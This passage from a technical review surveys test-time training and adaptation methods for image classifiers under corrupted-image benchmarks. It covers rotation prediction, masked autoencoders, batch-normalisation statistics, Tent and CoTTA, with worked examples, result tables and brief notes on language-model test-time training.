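| Clean CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
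| Clean ImageNet | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 |

On the corrupted images, the same-shift gain was about 2 points when the model was reset after each image. Without resets, it was 12.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 19.3 on ImageNet-C. A single image evidently provides only a little information about a corruption, and the online version accumulates it across images. On ImageNet-C, the online version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of the 50,000 images. Online updates did not help on glass blur, where accuracy was 6.7% before adaptation and 6.6% with the updates.

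The video frames test whether networks trained on still photographs can recognise objects in video. The gain varied greatly across the seven classes shared with CIFAR-10. With resets, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but stayed at 70.2% on airplanes. Sun and colleagues found that most of the airplane images had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation even if the network ignores the airplane. An airplane in an empty sky can also look plausible at any angle. The network learns little about objects from the rotation task when the task is trivial or impossible.

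CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 newer photographs that other researchers collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. People are equally accurate on both sets, but the source model makes about twice as many errors on the new set. Test-time training with resets raised the model's accuracy there by 0.8 percentage points, or 16 more correct images.

Sun and colleagues did not test whether an online model adapted to one corruption and then frozen does better on another. In their closest experiment, the noise in a stream grew gradually from severity 1 to 5. The online model lost accuracy more slowly than the source model, but it was still updating as the noise grew, so the difference is not a transfer gain. The online result on clean images doesn't measure transfer either, because its stream contained only clean images.

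The researchers had little reason to look for transfer, since they saw forgetting as harmless or even useful. They compared the online version with a domain adaptation method that trains on labelled clean images and the whole unlabelled test set together. The online version was more accurate on 13 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, although it had access to each test image only when it arrived. They attributed this to the other method having to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, while the online version can give up features that suit only clean ones.

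### When a step on one task helps with another

Sun and colleagues also proved a condition under which a step on the rotation task lowers the classification loss. Let g_m and g_s be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights θ that both tasks share. The theorem assumes that:

- the classification loss is convex in θ, so it never lies below any of its tangents
- the classification loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit that the weights move
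- neither gradient is ever longer than G
- the inner product ⟨g_m, g_s⟩ is greater than some positive number ε

A single step of size η = ε/(βG²) on the rotation loss then lowers the classification loss on that image. The main step in the argument uses smoothness, which limits how far the loss can curve upwards:

l_m(θ − ηg_s) ≤ l_m(θ) − η⟨g_m, g_s⟩ + (β/2)η²‖g_s‖²

With this step size, the middle term lowers the bound by more than ε²/(βG²), and the last term raises it by at most half that amount. The loss therefore falls by more than ε²/(2βG²). A lower loss means the network gives the correct class a higher probability, which may not be enough to change its answer.

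A small linear network shows what makes the gradients agree. Suppose a shared matrix A turns the input x into features, and the two branches weight these features by v and w to predict the numbers y₁ and y₂. With squared error as the loss for each task,

⟨g_m, g_s⟩ = (y₁ − vᵀAx)(y₂ − wᵀAx)(vᵀw)‖x‖²

The product is positive if both predictions are too high or both too low, and the branches weight the features in similar ways (vᵀw > 0). It is also positive if one prediction is too high, the other is too low, and vᵀw < 0.

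Deep networks do not have convex losses, so Sun and colleagues tested the idea experimentally. For each of the 75 conditions in CIFAR-10-C, they compared the average inner product with the improvement from test-time training. The correlation was 0.93 with resets and 0.89 online.

Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, call this explanation shallow, even though Yu Sun worked on both papers. They object that it replaces the unknown test distribution with another unknown, a task whose gradients happen to agree with those of classification. The criticism is fair if the aim is to choose a task in advance, because measuring g_m requires the correct label. Later work has tried to create the agreement during training. For example, *T3R* (2026) uses learned rotations to bring the gradients of the two tasks closer together in networks that process graphs.

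### The same argument for two shifts

The argument also works when the update and the test use different shifts. Let S_A be the average rotation loss on images with shift A, and L_B the average classification loss on images with shift B. After a small step on A, the loss on B is approximately

L_B(θ − η∇S_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η⟨∇L_B, ∇S_A⟩

A small gradient step on A lowers the loss on B if the inner product of the two gradients is positive, raises it if the inner product is negative, and barely changes it if the gradients are at right angles. If L_B is convex and the inner product is negative, a step of any size raises the loss, because a convex function never lies below its tangent.

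Two weights are enough for an example. Suppose both start at 0, and the losses are

S_A(θ) = ½‖θ − a‖² and L_B(θ) = ½‖θ − b‖²

so that a and b are the best weights for A and B. Let a = (2, 1). The gradient of S_A at the start is (−2, −1), and a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.2, 0.1). The table shows what happens to the loss on B for three choices of b.

| Best weights for B | Inner product at the start | Loss on B at the start | After one step on A | After adapting fully to A |
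|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 5 | 5 | 4.525 | 2.5 |
| (−3, 1) | −5 | 5 | 5.525 | 12.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

When b is (1, 3), the gradient of L_B is (−1, −3). Its inner product with (−2, −1) is 2 + 3 = 5, so the formula predicts a loss of 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.5, close to the exact value of 4.525. When b is (−3, 1), the gradient is (3, −1), the inner product is −6 + 1 = −5, and the predicted loss is 5.5.

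With b at (0.5, 0.5), the first step halves the loss on B, but adapting fully to A raises the loss on B to five times its starting value. The weights pass close to the best values for B and then move away from them. The initial gradients are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a long online run, which takes 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10-C.

A rotation step on A has to transfer across a change in both task and shift. Gradients from noise and blur could conflict even if rotation prediction works well on each separately. The 75 measurements by Sun and colleagues do not settle this, because both gradients in each measurement came from the same corruption.

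### Reconstructing hidden parts of the image

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced rotation prediction with a more general task, reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Their model, a masked autoencoder, divides an image into patches and hides most of them. Its encoder turns the visible patches into features, and its decoder uses those features to predict the hidden patches. The encoder was a large vision transformer already trained on this task with ImageNet images.

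The encoder stayed fixed while a classifier was trained on its features. Training the two together gave a more accurate source model on most corruptions but worked poorly with test-time training, because the encoder learned features that were useful only for classification, and updates on the reconstruction task destroyed them.

For each test image, the method takes 20 gradient steps, each on 128 copies of the image with a different random 75% of the patches hidden in each copy. The model then classifies the complete image, and the encoder and decoder are reset. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 rose from 32.1% to 43.3%, a same-shift gain of 11.2 points. The gain was 19.1 points on elastic transform and 0.8 on brightness. Accuracy also rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for standard models, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R,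 which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions.

Reconstruction also helped where rotation had failed. Gandelsman and colleagues picked five ImageNet classes that look much the same at any angle, including jellyfish. On 50 JPEG-compressed jellyfish images, training on rotation reduced the number of correct answers by six, while training on reconstruction increased it by five.

In reviewing earlier work, Gandelsman and colleagues write that robustness to one shift "often does not transfer to another", even when the two look similar. They cite the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues and a study of blur, and they do not test the claim on their own method. Their approach avoids the problem by adapting to each input afresh. They give two reasons for this:

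- Independent updates do not require the assumption that successive images come from the same distribution.
- The adapted model has to work on only one image, so it may overfit to it.

They also analyse a linear version of the method. The model predicts the answer from the direction in which the training data vary most, which is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix Σ. A corruption rotates the input by an unknown amount and produces x̃. Test-time training replaces Σ with

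M(α) = (1 − α)Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ

and uses the leading eigenvector of M(α) instead. At α = 0 the model ignores the test image, and at α = 1 it forgets the training data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gandelsman and colleagues prove that some α above 0 gives a lower average error than the fixed model. A single image is a noisy guide to the corruption, so the model should still keep some of what it learned in training.

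### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Most later methods do not use rotation. Xiao and Snoek list several replacements, including contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image. They warn that a network can overfit to any auxiliary task unless training keeps that task compatible with classification.

In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a conflict. When they adapted a Y-shaped network to CIFAR-10-C with a contrastive task, the distance between its features and those its classifier had learned to use grew from 83.0 to 107.5 after 20 rounds of updates. Their own method trains one encoder on labels and another on the contrastive task, then trains the contrastive encoder to match the first encoder's features. At test time, it updates only the contrastive encoder. With this method, the same kind of distance fell slightly,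 from 192.1 to 190.4.

The final accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 87.4%, compared with 80.2 to 82.9% for four earlier methods and 66.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Part of the improvement over the ResNet-50 came from the new training, since the model scored 71.7% before any test-time update. Updating the model on the same corruption it was tested on added the other 15.7 points. The gain from these updates was about 17 points on both CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, a corrupted dataset with 200 classes. Barbeau and colleagues scored each corruption separately and did not test the adapted weights on any other. They also do not state when the model was reset.

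Test-time training can help even without a distribution shift. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, argue that even large models are too small to represent everything in their training data well. Training on examples close to the test input lets a model temporarily "forget" irrelevant knowledge and use that capacity for the task at hand. In one ImageNet experiment, they trained a new final layer for each test image on its 50 most similar labelled training images, which raised accuracy from 71.3% to 72.6%. In their tests of different model sizes, larger models benefited less.

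If this explanation is right, part of the gain comes from the model getting worse at other things, and there is little reason to expect it to transfer. Hübotter and colleagues specialised a separate model for each prediction and did not test any of these models on unrelated images.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Another Angle*, revive rotation prediction for models that answer questions about images. They show the model an image and a rotated copy, then train it to write out the direction and angle of the rotation. For each question, training starts from the pretrained model and updates a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for eight steps. The gains are small. On MMVet, a test of multi-step reasoning about images, one model with three billion parameters improved from 61.8 to 62.5, and the largest gain for any of the four models was 2.0 points.

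Liu and colleagues also ran a small transfer test in that paper. They adapted the three-billion-parameter model to each original image, then blurred the image and asked the question. The adapted model did better than the source model in most of the six blur settings. In the one setting with figures in the text, it scored 55.4 and the source model 55.0, a transfer gain of 0.4 points. Blur lowered the adapted model's score by 7.1 points in that setting and the source model's by 6.8, although Liu and colleagues describe the adapted model as losing less to blur. The adapted model had already trained on a sharp copy of each test image, so the experiment does not show transfer to new images.

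### Language models

Language models can adapt to a single task at test time, usually with a few solved examples instead of unlabelled data. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each puzzle, they trained a new adapter to predict each example's answer from the other examples, with rotated and recoloured versions as extra data. This raised the accuracy of a model with eight billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1%. In a separate test on 80 puzzles with a smaller model, a single shared adapter solved seven fewer puzzles than separate adapters did, which they suggest may be due to conflicting gradients. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied language tasks, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. For example,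 training on logic problems with five objects helped with three-object problems and did not harm word sorting. More recent work on ARC still discards what the model learns from each puzzle. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) resets the model before the next puzzle, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) trains a new adapter for each task in ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the test.

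Other researchers adapt a language model to a whole benchmark and keep the new weights, which lets them measure transfer. One such method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples many answers to each unlabelled question and rewards those that agree with the majority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted two small models on one benchmark and tested them on others. The standard method raised scores on almost all the other benchmarks, and a version with a more detailed reward typically added another 2 to 5 points. The benchmarks include AIME 2024 and AMC, both sets of competition mathematics problems, so the result may be closer to transfer between two kinds of noise than to transfer from noise to blur.

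## Batch statistics and entropy minimisation on corrupted images

Two methods are simpler than training on rotations or hidden patches and, unlike that training, work on many classifiers without special preparation. The first only recomputes the statistics that a network uses to rescale its activations. The second, Tent, also tunes a small number of weights.

### Recomputing the statistics

In a convolutional network, the outputs of one filter across the whole image form a channel. Batch normalisation brings each channel to a standard scale by replacing an activation x with

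γ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns in training. For a batch of M images with W × H positions each,

μ = (1 / MWH) Σ x and σ² = (1 / MWH) Σ (x − μ)²

with both sums running over every position in every image.

During training, batch normalisation computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch. After training, the network normally uses fixed values estimated from the training data, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. When a corruption changes the activations, these source statistics no longer match them. Schneider and colleagues replaced them with statistics from the corrupted test images, which requires no labels or gradient steps.

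For example, suppose a channel has a source mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a certain stroke normally produces an activation of 1. Noise raises the mean to 2 and the standard deviation to 3, so the same stroke now produces 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The table shows the normalised value under three sets of statistics, before the network applies γ and β.

| Statistics | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
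| Source | (5 − 0) / 1 | 5 |
| The noisy batch's own | (5 − 2) / 3 | 1 |
| Frozen after a low-contrast batch | (5 − 0.2) / 0.3 | 16 |

Normalising the uncorrected value of 5 with the noisy batch's own statistics restores the original value of 1. Activations vary little in low-contrast images, so normalising with statistics from such a batch amplifies them. This is the right correction for low contrast, but on noisy images it gives 16, further from 1 than the uncorrected value. Frozen statistics from a similar kind of noise, with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 2.7, would give about 1.2. Whether a frozen correction helps or harms therefore depends on how similarly the two corruptions affect the network's activations.

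Small batches give unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues also tried mixing source statistics (s) with test statistics (t):

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

n is the number of test images, and N sets how many images the source statistics count for. If N equals n, the noisy activation in the example becomes 1.8 instead of 1, and with the frozen low-contrast statistics it becomes 6.6 instead of 16. Mixing reduces both the benefit of a useful correction and the damage from a wrong one.

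### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, add a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the predictions. For one image with class probabilities p_c, the entropy is

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33.

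For each batch, Tent recomputes μ and σ in every normalisation layer and classifies the images. It then takes one step on the average entropy H̄ of the batch:

γ ← γ − α ∂H̄/∂γ

β ← β − α ∂H̄/∂β

The scales and offsets make up less than 1% of the network's weights, and all other weights stay fixed. The step comes after the predictions, so it affects only later batches unless the model classifies the same images again.

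Wang and colleagues chose entropy because it is related to accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and entropy rose as the corruption became more severe. The table gives accuracy in percent at severity 5 for a 26-layer convolutional network. For these results, the model adapted to all the images before classifying them.

| Dataset | Source model | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
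|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 59.2 | 82.7 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 32.8 | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Recomputing the batch statistics accounts for most of the improvement on both datasets. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was 50.1% with recomputed statistics and 56.0% with Tent, averaged over all severities and using a single pass through the images.

### Which corruptions benefit

Guha Majumdar and Saha compared the two methods on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, using a wide 28-layer convolutional network and batches of 200 images. At severity 5, recomputing the statistics raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%, and Tent raised it to 81.4%, so the statistics alone provided 23.1 points of Tent's 24.9-point gain. The table gives the average same-shift gain over all severities, in percentage points.

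| Corruption group | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 | 28.0 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Digital | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Weather | 4.6 | 5.1 |

The source model made the most errors on noise corruptions. On impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition, its accuracy was 27.1%. Recomputing batch statistics raised this to 63.7%, and Tent raised it to 67.0%. The source model was already fairly accurate on most weather and digital corruptions, so adaptation had fewer errors to correct.

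Each method reduced accuracy in 6 or 7 conditions, sometimes only slightly. On the weakest brightness change, for example, accuracy fell by 1.1 points with Tent and by 0.8 with recomputed statistics.

Guha Majumdar and Saha are probably too cautious when they say that Tent's lead over recomputed statistics is not established. They cite the wide overlap between the confidence intervals for the two average gains (10.3 to 16.3 points for Tent and 9.4 to 15.1 for recomputed statistics), but the intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions are much harder than others, which affects both methods alike. Tent had the higher average at all five severities, although the study used only one source model.

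The study also tested EATA, a version of Tent that skips uncertain or redundant images and penalises large changes to important weights. Its accuracy differed from that of recomputed statistics by only 0.09 points on average, so its gradient steps had almost no effect. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to the filtering of uncertain images, but the redundancy filter may be a better explanation. This filter skips an image if the cosine similarity between the image's class probabilities and the running average of earlier ones is above 0.05. Once that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, so the filter would reject almost every image. A looser threshold could give quite different results.

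Recomputing batch statistics can do much more harm in a smaller network. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10-C, with statistics recomputed from 32 images of each corruption. The table gives accuracy in percent at severity 3. The last column shows networks of the same design trained on the corruption itself, as a rough upper limit.

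| Corruption | Source model | Recomputed statistics | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 |
| Motion blur | 65.9 | 75.6 | 90.4 |
| Snow | 76.7 | 70.4 | 90.0 |
| JPEG compression | 76.1 | 68.8 | 86.4 |
| Brightness | 90.4 | 82.6 | 91.6 |

For Gaussian noise, the new statistics closed about half of the gap to the upper limit. For snow, JPEG compression and brightness, they lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points. The estimated means may be part of the problem. When Benz and colleagues changed only the variances, the network's average accuracy over all corruptions and severities was 79.3%, compared with 73.0% when they changed both means and variances and 68.2% for the source model. On ImageNet-C, however, changing only the variances of a ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy from 39.2% to 34.2%, while changing both raised it to 48.7%.

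Most of the useful correction happens early in the network. In a ResNet-50 tested on CIFAR-10-C, replacing only the statistics in the first third of the layers gave 83.7% accuracy, slightly more than replacing all of them (83.1%). Replacing only those in the last third gave 74.5%, hardly better than the source model's 74.0%.

### How many images adaptation needs

A few images are enough to estimate most of a corruption's effect. Schneider and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.6% by combining the source statistics with statistics from batches of eight images. This was about four-fifths of the gain from using all 50,000 images of each condition, which raised accuracy to 50.7%. Without the source statistics, they needed about eight images just to do better than the source model.

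Adapting the batch statistics with a single image lowered the network's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4 when the source statistics were given the weight of 16 images. This score measures the network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network. Adapting with all 50,000 images lowered it to 62.2.

Benz and colleagues found a likely reason why so few images are enough. Batches of photographs with the same corruption had similar statistics even when they showed different objects, while the statistics of clean and noisy copies of the same photographs differed more. The statistics thus mainly reflect image style, which all images with the same corruption share.

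Their results also show that the correction carries over to new images. They estimated the statistics of each corruption from 32 images, froze those statistics, and tested the ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points, even though nearly all of the test images had played no part in the estimate. This is a same-shift gain, because the new images had the same corruption at the same severity.

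Larger batches are not always better for Tent. Guha Majumdar and Saha tried three batch sizes on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5. The source model's average accuracy was 68.5%.

| Batch size | Recomputed statistics (%) | Tent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| 128 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| 512 | 83.6 | 84.8 |

Recomputing the batch statistics worked better as batch size increased in all 12 conditions. Tent improved with batch size in only five, and in the other seven it did best with batches of 128. Larger batches give better estimates of the statistics but allow fewer gradient steps, since 10,000 images make 313 batches of 32 but only 20 batches of 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that this tradeoff explains Tent's results, but they did not vary the number of steps separately from batch size.

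Recomputing the statistics also helps little when a batch mixes different corruptions. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, accuracy rose only from 38.9% to 39.1%, because one mean and one standard deviation cannot fit noisy, blurred and low-contrast images at the same time.

Because images in a batch share statistics, malicious images can also change the predictions for other people's images. Suppose 190 ordinary images in a batch of 200 give a channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds ten images with activations of 20. The mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 4.5, so an ordinary activation of 5 becomes 0.9 after normalisation instead of 5. With Tent, the attacker's images also influence the gradient step, so the effect could last into later batches. Real images might not produce such extreme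 activations, but the normalisation formula does not limit their influence if they do.

### Networks that gain less

Recomputing batch statistics requires a network with batch normalisation. Some networks normalise each image separately, for example over groups of channels, and have no stored statistics to replace. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which had a mean corruption error of 72.4 on ImageNet-C. The standard ResNet-50 had a higher error before adaptation (76.7) but a much lower one after it (62.2).

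Very large training sets can also remove the benefit of recomputing the statistics. Recomputing them reduced the error score of one ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same design was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the score hardly changed (51.7 before and 51.6 after). For the largest version, it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. The source statistics of the models pretrained on Instagram images probably already suit many corrupted images.

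Vision transformers usually have layer normalisation, which computes a mean and standard deviation within each image. Tent can still tune the scales and offsets in these layers, but it has no batch statistics to re-estimate, and that step provides most of its gain in convolutional networks. *ViDA* found a smaller gain for a vision transformer than for a ResNet-50 when it tested Tent on ImageNet-C at severity 5 without resetting the model between corruptions. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 49.0% for the transformer and from 18.0% to 37.4% for the ResNet-50.

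*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* found no average gain from adaptation for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-100-C. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy at severity 5 without adaptation and with Tent, SAR and EATA. SAR filters out unreliable images and looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

| Corruption | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
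| Gaussian noise | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Shot noise | 42.4 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| Fog | 57.1 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| Contrast | 44.0 | 39.8 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| JPEG compression | 57.5 | 57.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| Mean of all 15 types | 61.6 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

The differences in the mean are about as large as the expected variation between runs, which the paper puts at 0.3%. Small gains on noise cancelled out larger losses on fog and, with Tent and EATA, on contrast.

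Adaptation can still work with this architecture. PEA, which aligns the statistics of the transformer's internal features layer by layer, reached 75.7% in the same comparison. Doloriel and colleagues also got better results with Tent and SAR on the same benchmark and type of transformer, where Tent raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.9% and SAR raised it to 73.8%. Their models kept their updates from one corruption to the next, and the different starting accuracies show that the two studies used different source models. Learning rates and batch sizes may also have differed. SAR gained 9.2 points in their study but lost 0.3 in the other, which suggests that these choices matter a great deal.

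### How confident errors reinforce themselves

Tent's loss contains no information about whether a prediction is correct. With two classes, let z be the score of the first class minus the score of the second, and let p be the probability of the first class. The slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

A step that lowers the entropy moves z further from zero, which makes the more probable class even more probable.

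Suppose the model wrongly gives the first class a probability of 0.6, where the size of the slope is about 0.10. If further steps raise the probability to 0.9, the size grows to about 0.20, so the updates reinforce the error more strongly. The slope weakens only when the model is almost certain, falling to about 0.05 in size at a probability of 0.99.

Tent can still correct errors because all the images in a batch share the same scales (γ) and offsets (β), so each change affects every image. Wang and colleagues point out that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the leading class. In a batch, if most of the large gradients come from correct predictions, the update may also correct some wrong ones, but if most come from errors, it may make correct predictions wrong. Sharing the parameters does not rule out a trivial solution,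 since the entropy is also zero if the model confidently puts every image in the same class, and this collapse can happen on long streams.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on digits, Tent improved one model and harmed another. One pass raised the accuracy of a model trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, from 81.8% to 90.0% on MNIST's handwritten digits. Tent lowered the accuracy of a model trained on MNIST from 28.7% to 20.2% on SVHN. Both models recognised the same ten classes, but the one trained on MNIST began with far more errors for Tent to reinforce.

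Starting accuracy does not fully explain when Tent fails. Guha Majumdar and Saha's source model classified only 27.1% of images with severe impulse noise correctly, yet Tent still helped. The new batch statistics had raised accuracy to 63.7% before any gradient steps, so the entropy loss started from mostly correct predictions. A transformer does not get this initial gain from new batch statistics. Even so, Tent slightly improved the transformer in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* on Gaussian noise, where it started at 42.0%, and harmed it on contrast, where it started at 44.0%.

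Making a model more confident also cannot restore information it has lost. *Uniformity First* tested a version of CLIP that was 67.0% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs but averaged 23.1% on ImageNet-C. Its internal representations of corrupted images were less spread out, so they held less information for telling the images apart. Adding the name of the corruption to the text descriptions did not improve the average accuracy (22.7%). The paper's method therefore spreads the representations out first and puts more weight on confidence later.

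### Freezing the model and testing it on other corruptions

In a network with batch normalisation, each new batch replaces the statistics, so only Tent's changes to the scales and offsets carry over from one corruption to the next. At severity 5, those changes added only 1.9 points to the accuracy that Guha Majumdar and Saha obtained with statistics alone. Testing the whole correction therefore requires freezing the statistics too.

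In *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness*, Rezaei and Norouzzadeh (2023) put statistics from each corruption in ImageNet-C into a ResNet-18 and measured how its accuracy on every corruption changed from that of the source model. This gave both same-shift and transfer gains. Statistics from one corruption often reduced accuracy on other types considerably, but the gain carried over between similar corruptions, such as different kinds of noise. In the invented channel, too, frozen statistics helped with similar noise but did harm when they came from low-contrast images.

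Rezaei and Norouzzadeh store a separate set of statistics for each corruption and choose between them for every image. A small network identifies the corruption from the image's frequency spectrum. On ImageNet-C, it identified the right one of 16 options, including clean images, 65.9% of the time, and it mostly confused similar corruptions that need similar statistics. A ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 38.1% to 42.4%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 75.0%. The system avoids the harm from wrong statistics, but it needs sample images of every corruption in advance, so it provides no transfer to an unseen shift.

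A vision transformer has no batch statistics to recompute, so freezing its weights freezes everything that adaptation changed. *ViDA* adapted a vision transformer to the first five or seven corruption types in ImageNet-C, then froze it and tested it on the rest. The table gives Tent's transfer gains in percentage points.

| Held-out corruption | After five types (noise, defocus and glass blur) | After seven types (also motion and zoom blur) |
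|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | +2.5 | used for adaptation |
| Zoom blur | +2.0 | used for adaptation |
| Snow | +4.2 | +5.6 |
| Frost | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| Fog | +1.1 | +5.9 |
| Brightness | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| Contrast | −2.6 | +7.7 |
| Elastic transform | +1.9 | +2.3 |
| Pixelate | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| JPEG compression | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Mean | +1.7 | +4.0 |

Nearly all of these gains are positive, unlike most of the effects of frozen batch statistics. They are also fairly large for this model, since Tent improved its accuracy by only 4.8 points on average when adapting continuously through all 15 corruption types. A transformer may transfer more of its gain partly because the correction is gentler and involves no new batch statistics, which could fit another corruption badly.

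Adapting to more corruption types did not always produce larger gains. In *ViDA*, Tent gained an average of only 0.4 points on the last five types after adapting to the first ten. Doloriel and colleagues held out the same five types and found that Tent gained 2.5 points. SAR gained an average of 5.4 points in their test, including 11.4 on contrast.

On CIFAR-10-C, Doloriel and colleagues tested 12 adapted models, and nine had higher average accuracy than the source model on the five held-out corruption types. All 12 were less accurate on pixelated images, although two lost at most 0.2 points. RoTTA, a method designed for changing streams of images, raised average accuracy by 9.3 points. It raised accuracy on low-contrast images by 41.7 points but lowered it on pixelated images by 7.6 points.

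## Streams in which one corruption follows another

Freezing a model after it adapts to one corruption gives the clearest test of what carries over to the next, but few studies do this. Most large comparisons since 2022 use continual test-time adaptation, in which the model keeps updating through a sequence of corruptions. The model starts each new corruption with the updates from earlier ones, so these streams test transfer indirectly, and on far more data than the frozen tests.

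### The standard stream

In the usual protocol, the 15 corruption types arrive one after another at severity 5, starting with the three kinds of noise and ending with JPEG compression. The model classifies each batch and then updates on it, and it receives no signal when the corruption changes. The formal definition in the survey by Maharana and colleagues also rules out resetting the model.

The survey names two main dangers, error accumulation and catastrophic forgetting. Error accumulation is the same self-reinforcing mistakes that can make Tent fail. Catastrophic forgetting usually means losing accuracy on earlier tasks in continual learning with labels, but here it mainly means losing abilities the source model had. Most methods try to protect those abilities, and few try to preserve what the model learned from earlier corruptions.

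The forward transfer defined by Nguyen and colleagues separates what the model kept from corruption A from what it is learning on corruption B. It compares a run that continues from A with one that starts B from the source model:

carry-over effect = acc(B | A, then B) − acc(B | B)

The carry-over effect can be negative even when the transfer gain is positive. Suppose the source model scores 50% on B, and adapting it only on A raises this to 60%. If adapting the source model directly on B gives 80%, but adapting it on A and then B gives 75%, the transfer gain is 10 points and the carry-over effect is −5 points.

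### How CoTTA works

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called CoTTA for such streams. It keeps two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, which both start as the source model. For each batch, it takes four steps:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities q. If the source model is not confident about the batch, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 altered copies, with random changes such as blur, noise and flips.
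2. The student takes a gradient step that brings its own probabilities p closer to q, using the loss −Σ_c q_c log p_c.
3. The teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ: θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ. With α = 0.99, a teacher weight of 1.00 becomes 1.01 if the student's is 2.00.
4. Each student weight has a 1% chance of returning to its source value.

CoTTA uses the teacher's prediction as its final answer. Because the teacher changes slowly, one bad batch does little damage. Unlike Tent, CoTTA updates all the network's weights.

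The random restoration in the last step acts as a gradual reset. At 200 images per batch, each corruption in CIFAR-10-C takes 50 batches. The chance that a given weight avoids restoration is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) over one corruption and less than 1% over ten. Knowledge from early corruptions can last longer in the teacher, whose predictions keep pulling the student back.

Each part of the method helped on CIFAR-10-C. Tent without resets averaged 79.3% accuracy. A student and teacher alone reached 81.7%, averaging over altered copies raised this to 82.6%, and random restoration raised it to 83.8%.

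### Tent with and without a reset at each change

Wang, Fink and colleagues also ran Tent on this stream with a reset whenever the corruption changed. In deployment, the times of these changes would be unknown, but the comparison isolates the carry-over effect. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the corruptions in stream order.

| Corruption | Source model | Tent, reset at each change | Tent, no resets | Carry-over effect |
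|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 27.7 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Shot noise | 34.3 | 76.5 | 79.4 | +2.9 |
| Impulse noise | 27.1 | 67.0 | 71.4 | +4.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.1 | 88.0 | 85.6 | −2.4 |
| Glass blur | 45.7 | 68.2 | 68.9 | +0.7 |
| Motion blur | 65.2 | 86.3 | 83.5 | −2.8 |
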